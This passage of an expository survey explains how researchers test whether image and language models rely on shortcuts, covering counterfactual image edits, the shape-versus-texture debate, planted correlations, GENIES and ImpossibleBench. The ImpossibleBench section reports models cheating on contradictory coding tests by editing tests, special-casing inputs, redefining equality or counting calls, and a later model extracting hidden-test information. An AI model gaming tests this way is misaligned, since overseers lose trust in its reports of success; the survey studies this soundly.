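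The share of changed answers rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten levels, so it was a much weaker sign of the problem.

As a control, Xing and colleagues flipped, slightly distorted or recoloured the original images without using the generator. The share of answers that changed stayed flat as bias increased, so the classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any disturbance. The control images lack the generator's artefacts, so they cannot show whether those artefacts changed any answers. Artefacts alone are unlikely to explain the rise, because the same generator edited the images at every level of bias. They could still account for part of the 11%, as could the modest link between view and fluid in the least biased set. Passing each image through the generator without changing the view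 would be a closer control.

A more serious concern is that editing the view may also alter the signs of disease. When Xing and colleagues evaluated RadCF's view changes with separate classifiers, the fluid classifier's prediction matched the original label in only 73% of the edited images. Some of the mismatches must be classifier errors, since its AUC on real images was between 0.81 and 0.86. But if an edit removes the fluid, a diagnostic model should change its prediction, and the test will wrongly count the change as reliance on the view.

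The measured success rate of the edits also depends on which classifier judges them. Six classifiers judged the same images, which RadCF had edited to add or remove fluid, and the success rate ranged from 32% to 47%. The classifiers ranked RadCF and the other editing methods in almost the same order, so comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than any single rate.

Xing and colleagues also used generated images to reduce the classifier's reliance on view, by adding copies of the training images with the view switched. A classifier trained on a generator's images could learn to handle that generator's edits, then pass a test made with the same generator without being any more reliable on real images. They therefore used one version of RadCF for training and another for testing. The table shows the results at the highest level of bias.

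| Training data | AUC, real images | AUC, edited images | Answers changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59% |
| Extra copies of rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 47% |
| Ordinary distortions of the images | 0.714 | 0.528 | 66% |
| Generated changes of view | 0.712 | 0.683 | 12% |

The four methods have nearly the same AUC on real images, but the share of changed answers is far lower with the generated images. The individual rates are imprecise, because the 59% has a standard deviation of 20 points across five training runs and the earlier experiment gave 47% at the same level of bias. The two generators also use the same basic method and may share quirks, so a generator of a different design would be a stronger test.

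For text, a language model can make the edits. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) requires such an editor to give the shortcut feature the chosen value, preserve everything relevant to the label, and produce text that could have appeared in the training data.

If the editor does this, and the classifier has learned the true probabilities in its training data, the edit shows how strong the shortcut was. For a text *x* with the shortcut set to *s* or *s*′, the classifier's log-odds for label 1 differ by

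λ(*s*) − λ(*s*′), where λ(*s*) = log [ *P*(*s* | label 1) / *P*(*s* | label 0) ].

Suppose a classifier identifies nurses from short biographies. In its training data, 80% of nurses' biographies use "she" and 20% use "he", while the proportions are reversed for everyone else. If the pronoun is independent of the text's relevant content within each group, changing "she" to "he" should lower the log-odds that someone is a nurse by 2 log 4, or about 2.8. A classifier that was 99% sure would still be 86% sure after the edit. Its answer would stay the same, so a test that counts only changed answers would miss the shortcut.

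Measuring the size of the shift could also help when several shortcuts mask one another, as in the eight-cue experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack*.

Matton and colleagues point out that changing the shortcut to one value may take only a small, natural substitution, while changing it to another takes a longer or less fluent rewrite. The model's answer could then shift because of the awkward wording.

### A model that ignores everything

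A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring information, so researchers also need cases in which that information matters. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or white person, or a woman or a man. They sorted the pairs into three kinds.

| Kind | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
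|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the detail | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The study's starting model shows why the dependent pairs are needed. Demir and colleagues trained it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people. It treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. It would have ranked above more useful models on a test made up only of invariant pairs.

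Further training with a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses, made the language model more helpful but also increased the difference between its responses to the two groups. The reward model partly caused this increase. When it scored the same response under both prompts, the score was higher under the prompt that mentioned a white person in 69% of comparisons, and under the one that mentioned a man in 74%. Both figures would be about 50% if the reward model favored neither group.

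For dependent pairs, three AI judges marked down responses that were generic, evasive or based on stereotypes. A judge could give more than half marks for using the demographic detail only after naming a specific claim or recommendation that made the response better than one that ignored the detail. Changing the pronouns did not count, so a model that ignored every detail could not score well on this measure.

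Demir and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of pair, but discouraged differences only on the invariant ones. On dependent pairs, the judges' scores stayed close to the starting model's, whereas ordinary reward training lowered them. However, on separate multiple-choice questions where the groups required different treatment, the method that did best on invariant pairs produced fewer correct answers than ordinary training.

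There is no simple way to count changed answers when responses are free-form. One of the methods trained the model to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts. The trained model did well on multiple-choice tests, but its longer responses to the two prompts started out alike and then diverged. When asked how to reach a savings goal, it gave a white user general advice but repeatedly steered a black user towards black-led organisations.

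The judges' scores are a less direct measure than true pairs. Each judge saw only one response and had to imagine how it would have scored the same response with the demographic detail swapped. All three judges gave the same score in 65% to 81% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. The sorting of pairs is also open to dispute. Another language model sorted them, following a policy written with experts, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about when a demographic detail should change the answer.

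## Should a test put two cues in conflict or remove one?

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A conflict test shows which of two cues a model follows, using images in which the cues point to different answers. A removal test takes one cue away and measures how much accuracy the model loses. A dispute began in 2018 over whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture, and in it the two designs have led to opposite conclusions about the same network.

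Texture means surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin. A model could easily use it as a shortcut, because cat fur in a photograph nearly always belongs to a cat. But texture is a less obvious shortcut than the background in Waterbirds, because the fur is part of the animal.

### The cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began by removing cues. They showed people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) ordinary photographs, greyscale versions, black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks recognised nearly all the photographs, in colour or in grey, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. The networks may have needed the missing texture, but the unfamiliar style could also explain the failure, since they had never trained on drawings.

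The team therefore made images that contain both cues, using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. When they repainted a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

The 1,280 images cover 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, with five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape with a texture. The analysis excludes 80 images because their shape and texture come from the same category. All four networks had correctly classified every source picture before the mixing.

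The score is

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ),

where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that name the shape's category and *n*ₜ the number that name the texture's. Any other answer is ignored. The instructions told participants that no answer was right or wrong.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and name the texture.

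Geirhos and colleagues attribute the networks' behaviour to their training data. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranks the right label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet pictures, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. When the team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

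Researchers still use conflict images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) relies on a set of them to argue that language guidance during training shifts networks from texture towards shape.

### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers everything with elephant skin, including the background, while the cat takes up only part of the picture. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much this matters by altering the original images and giving them to an ordinary ResNet-50.

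| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers that name either category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object shrunk to 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object shrunk to 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% |

The network is the same in every row, so the score depends heavily on the images. Shrinking an object favours shape because halving its height and width leaves half its outline length but only a quarter of its textured area. In experiments with artificial pictures, Wolff and Wolff found that networks tended to follow whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a colour or a texture.

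Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background out in steps, and shape bias rose in every model they tested. For each set of three images, they checked whether the model's internal representation of the first was closer to that of the image with the same shape or the one with the same texture. By this measure, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 2% to slightly above half. The measure includes every trial, so discarded answers cannot explain the change.

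A white background isn't neutral either, because it makes the outline stand out as well as removing texture. Neither 66% nor 21% can therefore be taken as the network's true shape bias. The original study included a control with silhouette-shaped patches of texture on a white background, and the networks' texture bias was weaker there but did not disappear. Wolff and Wolff point out that filling a silhouette erases the contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps.

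The background alone cannot explain why people and networks differed, because both saw the same images. Participants answered by clicking one of 16 icons, each showing the shape of a category. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this encouraged answers based on shape, which may have contributed to the difference.

People may also have had trouble recognising the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both cues in the original images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Someone who cannot recognise the texture has little choice but to name the shape, so naming it does not show a preference for shape.

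### What the ratio hides

A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, though it recognises ten times as much. Shape bias can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

Kim and colleagues observed something like this when they stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary images fell, but shape bias on the conflict images rose. On their own test, described below, the networks became worse at recognizing each cue.

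The set of permitted answers also affects the result. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the conflict test only considers the 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16. With all labels allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted ones, so the restriction makes the networks look much more reliant on shape than they are.

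One way to avoid the ratio is to measure shape recognition by itself. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it gets both right, which would happen about 1% of the time by guessing among the nine categories. This is a counterfactual pair in which the local texture stays fixed and the arrangement changes.

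ResNet-50 scored 17%. Two models of similar design, with ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75%, scored 24% and 78%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test has 72 pairs and that each pair changes a score by 1.4 percentage points. Even with so few pairs, the difference between those two models is far too large to be chance.

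Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the network. This is probably because both methods make networks use texture less without making them much better at recognising whole shapes.

### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the conflict images. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black. The texture images are patches cut from inside the object and rearranged, so they contain no outline.

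The study measured agreement between people with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.

| | Original conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people, shape | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between people, texture | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| People's accuracy, shape | 78% | 99% |
| People's accuracy, texture | 42% | 87% |
| Networks' accuracy, shape | 4% | 46% |
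| Networks' accuracy, texture | 21% | 63% |

The new images are clearly easier for both people and networks to recognise. The 46% is especially useful because Geirhos and colleagues had given up on line drawings as too unfamiliar, yet networks can recognise many of them when the classes are well chosen.

REFINED-BIAS scores each cue separately by dividing 1 by the correct label's rank among all the labels, then averaging over the images. A network that ranks the correct label first for one image and fourth for another scores (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. It was 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

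That 0.49 is hard to interpret as a preference, because no image contains two cues to choose between. The shape score comes from classes such as hourglasses and the texture score from classes such as strawberries, so choosing different classes could change the ratio. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive classes, the results were mixed and mostly not statistically significant. A network that can recognise a bare outline may still ignore outlines in ordinary photographs, where texture is also available. The separate scores are more informative than their ratio, since they show what a network can do with each cue.

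The study's main check on the benchmark is also partly circular, because the evidence for the benchmark is that shape preference rose after training methods the researchers expected to raise it. The anagram results offer some independent support, since both tests indicate that adversarial training does not improve shape recognition.

### Removing a cue from ordinary photographs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network could follow texture when cues conflict because texture is more conspicuous, even if the network does not need it in normal use. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs from 16 categories.

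To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up what they call local shape, such as a face. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

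| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Removing local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The cues ranked in the same order in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. However, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape, so the dependence comes largely from training. Networks of the same design also relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical ones.

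Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the team drew the edges from a shuffled picture over the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with only the lines added and 7% after shuffling. The lines could account for nearly half of the loss at that grid size, although they also interrupt some of the picture's own contours. ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, scored 91% and 35%, so the lines explain much less of its loss.

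The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define shape and texture differently. The 2018 study counts a picture filled with small bottles as a bottle texture, but each bottle has an outline, which the 2025 study would call local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the conflict result may have reflected reliance on local shape. Both studies' results are compatible with a network that recognises small patterns and makes little use of how they fit together. So are ResNet-50's low anagram score and the fact that it kept 83% of its accuracy when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled.

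### Matching the damage

The loss of accuracy depends on how much the network uses a cue and how much information about the category the alteration destroys. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of their alterations and found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape. The two scales are not comparable, but the figures suggest that shuffling removed shape more thoroughly than smoothing removed texture.

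People also lost more accuracy without local shape (24%) than without texture (2%). Their scores can serve as a standard for how hard the altered pictures are, and the basic ResNet-50 did 18 points worse than that standard without texture and 49 points worse without local shape. This comparison still favours the 2025 conclusion, but people are not a neutral standard, because they too rely on some cues more than others.

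Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure both kinds of damage on one scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). It measures how much harder the categories are to tell apart after an alteration.

1. Describe each unaltered image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions. No neural network is involved.
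2. Find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate *J* = *S*_B / *S*_W. Here *S*_B is how far the category averages lie from the overall average, and *S*_W is how far the images lie from their own category's average. Both are sums of squared distances over all the images.
4. Alter the images and calculate *J* again, using the same combinations of measurements.

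The index is then

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(unaltered).

It is 0 if the categories are as well separated as before. If *J* falls from 4 to 1, it is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture by blurring the picture and shape by warping it, each at many strengths, and compared the effects at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping. The team concludes that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the 2025 result.

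However, they had also changed the alterations. They replaced shuffling with warping, which avoids the artificial edges, and replaced the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blurring. In a preliminary comparison that used one strength of each alteration and did not match the damage, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. Three of the other four convolutional networks also kept more accuracy under warping. The new alterations were therefore enough to reverse the verdict for most of the networks without matching. Calculating the SDI for the 2025 alterations would show whether matching alone also reverses it.

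Blurring also damages shape. At the strength used in the preliminary comparison, two measures of how well an image keeps its edges fell to 79% and 57% of their original values, while warping left the texture measures at about 81%. So some of the loss under blurring may come from fuzzy outlines.

The index uses the same 800 images to find the best combinations and to calculate *J* for the unaltered images, which probably makes the categories look better separated than they would in new images. The measurements may also be more sensitive to one alteration than the other for reasons unrelated to the category. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions depend on the chosen alterations, models, images and measurements.

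Another way to measure the damage is to train a network on the altered pictures and see how well it does. The 2018 study provides such a figure for texture. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79% of repainted pictures, compared with 16% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The repainted pictures therefore still contained plenty of information about shape that the ordinary network did not use, though it was also at a disadvantage because it had never seen painted styles. Training a network on shuffled or warped pictures would give a comparable figure for shape.

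### Preference and reliance

The two designs would measure different things even with perfect images. A conflict test measures *preference*, which is the cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. A removal test measures *reliance*, which is how much the network's accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue. The table shows four invented networks that classify every ordinary image correctly.

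| Network | Answer in a conflict | Without texture | Without shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use either cue, but texture outweighs shape | texture | right | right |
| Can use either cue, but shape outweighs texture | shape | right | right |
| Uses only texture | texture | wrong | right |
| Needs both cues | neither | wrong | wrong |

The first and third networks get the same result on the conflict test, although the third would fail completely without texture. The first and second get the same result on the removal test, although they give opposite answers to every conflict image. Removing one cue at a time can also hide reliance, as with the eight cues in *Peel, Don't Whack*, so it helps to remove cues in combination too. Burgert and colleagues did this and found that networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

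Whether to remove a cue or put it in conflict should depend on how the cue will fail in use. A hospital that wants to know how well a model detects collapsed lungs before treatment needs a removal test, using X-rays without chest drains. If it is worried about false alarms in patients whose lungs have healed but who still have a drain, it needs a conflict test, using X-rays in which the drain points to the wrong answer.

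Neither design establishes how much weight a cue ought to get. When the answer is a number, psychologists have a standard for this. They let two cues disagree slightly and compare the weight each one gets with the weight it deserves, given how accurate it is alone. If the errors are independent, the ideal weight for the first cue is

*w*₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the two cues' errors. A cue with errors twice as large as the other's should get a weight of 0.2. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applied this method to models that received an image and a piece of text about the same quantity. The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The method doesn't carry over directly to cats and elephants, because there is no answer halfway between them.

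The dispute also leaves open whether using texture is a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that among networks of the same design, those better at recognising either cue also tended to be more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Texture is a shortcut only if the designers want the model to work where texture is missing or misleading.

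## How are such tests built for language models and agents?

The tests described so far begin with a correlation that someone found in the training data. McCoy and colleagues could count the 261 examples that contradict the word-overlap rule because MNLI is public and fairly small. Developers usually keep a large language model's training text secret, and it is too vast for anyone to list the shortcuts in it. Testers therefore often don't know which correlation to break.

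One way around this is to plant a correlation. Researchers train the model further on a small dataset in which two features always go together, then test it on examples where they don't. Another way is to leave the model unchanged and give it a task in which a suspected shortcut would lead to a different answer from the one they want.

### Planting a correlation

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell computer code from ordinary prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Because language and text type are perfectly correlated, the training data can't show whether the model has learned to recognise code or Spanish. Testing the model on English code and Spanish prose shows which it has learned.

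| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

In 2026, researchers tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the model sorted the test passages by language. They then ran the same kind of contest between 37 features of text, each with two values, such as formal or casual, true or false, and capitals or normal type. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four cells. They trained on each of these pairs in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

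Another language model wrote most of the passages, and a third checked that each had the intended features. Passages in both classes used the same pool of topics so that topic could not become another shortcut.

The researchers compared two ways of making a classifier. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights until it gives the right label. A *probe* leaves the weights unchanged and fits a linear classifier to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

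They scored each contest by the log-odds that the classifier followed one feature instead of the other, averaged over the two test cells. Averaging cancels any preference for one label. A model that answers X to everything seems to follow language on Spanish prose and content on English code, so its score is about zero. HANS cannot cancel such a preference because its shortcut always predicts the same label.

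The results were regular enough to give every feature a single number, its *strength* *s*, much as chess players have ratings. The predicted score of a contest between features *A* and *B* is

*D*(*A*, *B*) ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*).

If the strengths are 5 and 2, for example, the difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of *A*. When the researchers calculated the strengths without one pair and then used them to predict that pair's winner, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. But the two methods ranked the features differently, so a feature's strength depends on the training method as well as the text.

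Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One test pitted emotional tone against lying, using a flat-toned passage about clockwork engines under the Atlantic that cause the tides. Every sentence was false, but the classifier grouped the passage with the unemotional ones at odds of about 270 to 1. A developer who trains a lie detector on examples that also differ in tone could easily end up with a tone detector. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model strengthened all these safety-related features, harmfulness most of all, but most still ranked low.

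Reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changed which one the fine-tuned model classified by. The model classified by mood after fine-tuning on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but by confidence when the moods were swapped. The same thing happened with sycophancy and hedging. Assigning each feature a single strength can't predict this, since *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*) is the same in both directions, and the researchers could not explain it. This effect almost never occurred with probes. Tests that plant a correlation in a fine-tuned model should therefore plant it in both directions.

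The researchers also added one of the missing cells to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature. The classifier then got the remaining cell right in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of those failures involved features such as lying. So a developer who notices the problem and adds English code to the training data can't assume that the model will handle Spanish prose.

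When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label. This failure makes chance-level scores on Colored MNIST hard to interpret.

The researchers had an AI system carry out most of the experiments from their ideas, and they did not review the code in detail. Their biggest worry is that they checked only a sample of the generated passages. They think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The rankings were similar in several larger models, including two from other developers, which supports the findings, though a fault in the passages could have affected those results too.

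The contests measure only which feature a model picks up from new data when both features fit equally well. They don't identify any shortcuts the model learned in its original training, which may be quite different.

### Separating ability from generalisation

In an older benchmark, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) planted correlations in reward models. They trained the models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They built 69 such shifts between training and test data and collected 15 difficult ones into the benchmark.

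In one of the stronger results, the language model LLaMA-30B chose the right response to 84% of questions about US history after training on Python programming problems. It might have learned what following an instruction means, or only to prefer accurate and helpful responses, since the response that follows an instruction is usually also accurate and helpful. To separate these possibilities, Clymer and colleagues wrote tests in which some instructions asked for a wrong answer and others mentioned a reward for disobeying, such as $100 for answering in capitals when the instruction forbade it.

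A low score on such a test could mean that the model lacks the ability to do the task. To check, Clymer and colleagues trained the same model on up to 650 examples of the target task and recorded its score, which they call *target-tuned capability*. The ratio is the *elicitation*:

elicitation = score after training on the original task / score after training on the target task.

The table shows five of the shifts. Raven matrices are puzzles about completing a pattern.

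| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Target-tuned capability | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% | 45% |
| Python code | Questions about common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% | 63% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% | 50% |
| Raven matrices | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% | 13% |
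| Raven matrices | Prompts that invite flattery | 94.4% | 96.8% | 98% |

In the first four rows, the model could do much better than it did, so lack of ability does not explain the low scores. *WILDS* recommends a similar comparison for wheat fields.

Guessing between two responses scores 50%, so an elicitation of about 50% may mean that nothing carried over. The 13% is more informative, because a model that is wrong that often must be following something, presumably the tempting answer.

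Target-tuned capability can also be too high. After extra training, a smaller LLaMA reached 99% on puzzles about ordering objects, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that it had learned a new trick for those puzzles rather than shown an ability it already had. A model can also learn a shortcut from the target data. In the flattery tests, certain prompts always went with the correct answers, so Clymer and colleagues measured capability on a version without those prompts.

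In one of the shifts, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. The model kept choosing by length even when 10% of the training examples came from the reversed set. Its training error fell almost to zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions and kept the rule, as the Waterbirds networks did. In one of the flattery shifts, by contrast, about six examples out of 650 changed the result completely.

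A method that reads a direction from the model's activations appeared to fix this. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is roughly a perfect correction, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.00. However, a random direction scored 0.52. The untrained model was wrong on nearly every example, so even guessing was a large improvement.

The planted correlations were not the only influence on these models. In 70% of the test examples, LLaMA-30B chose the response to which it had assigned the higher probability before the new training. It chose the correct response in only 66%. Clymer and colleagues suspected that the model was using probability as a shortcut, but a follow-up gave that idea little support. They think the model may instead favour kinds of response that are common on the internet, such as agreeable ones. If so, the original training still influenced the answers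 after the new training, and a test that breaks only the planted correlation would miss that influence.

### Conflicts at test time

A tester who suspects that the original training influences a model's answers in a particular way can test for that directly. For a model that reads images, the tester can alter a familiar picture, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a well-known three-stripe logo, and ask how many stripes it has. Answering from memory gives three, while counting the stripes in the image gives four. The unaltered logo is the aligned example, and an unfamiliar pattern with four stripes is a useful control, since a model that miscounts those stripes has a problem with counting.

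*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates a similar conflict for programming. The model receives a specification, which describes what the program should do, and unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A correct program normally passes the tests, so a model can succeed by aiming at either. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests to contradict the specification, so that any program that passes must violate the specification. They call the pass rate the cheating rate.

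ImpossibleBench alters tests in two ways. A *one-off* alteration changes a single expected result, so that a function that should return 4 has to return 5. A *conflicting* alteration keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so that the function has to return both 4 and 5. ImpossibleBench applies these alterations to LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and to SWE-bench, where the task is to repair real software with many files.

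A language model wrote the alterations, so some were faulty. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct repair and an empty repair against each altered test and discarded the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench and did not check those alterations this way.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and o3 on 49%. In every case, the models had been instructed not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

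The models cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counting how often the test had called a function and changing the answer accordingly. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating attempts on the conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time.

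The cheating rate counts only successful cheating, so it depends on both a model's willingness to cheat and its skill at cheating, just as accuracy on an inverted test depends on both reliance on the shortcut and ability. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails every time scores 0%, the same as a model that never tries. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, and greater skill may account for part of that increase. The skill required may also help explain why GPT-5 cheated less often on the conflicting tasks, where a simple special case is not enough to cheat successfully.

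On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt contradicted itself on these tasks by telling the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so a model that passed the tests had at least obeyed half of the request. That contradiction can't fully explain the cheating, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under a second prompt that didn't tell them to pass the tests.

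Cheating also fell when the models could end the task by asking for human help. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance on the original tasks.

Impossible tasks are a conflict test, measuring which of two goals a model follows when it can't satisfy both. A cheating rate of 54% on them therefore doesn't mean that the model cheated in 54% of its ordinary successes. Ordinary tasks have an honest solution, and a model may look for a trick only after failing to find it. Consistent with this, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

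Those models date from 2025, but the behaviour has persisted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

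### Agents that search for files

An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, and its *harness* is the program that controls what the model sees and how it uses the tools. Developers can have another AI system revise the harness repeatedly and keep the version with the best benchmark score. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a revision can exploit a pattern in the benchmark, such as where it usually stores the evidence. Testing on new questions with the same layout does not expose this, for the same reason that an in-distribution test misses a shortcut.

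To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 arithmetic questions about invented accounts. Each question comes with twelve documents, of which two contain the necessary figures and ten are decoys. Five cues could give the right documents away:

- a short file name
- a place near the top of the folder tree
- a high rank in the search results
- the position of the relevant entries in the file
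- the file's format

In the original version, seven eighths of the evidence documents have the favoured value of each cue, compared with half of the decoys. In the balanced version, half of the documents in each group have it, so no cue or combination of cues helps to tell evidence from decoys. The table shows the accuracy of one model with four harnesses.

| Harness | Original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
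| Unmodified | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve, an existing method of revision | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Revised using scores from the balanced version | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| CHASE, the method from *Bad Genius* | 87.2% | 38.3% |

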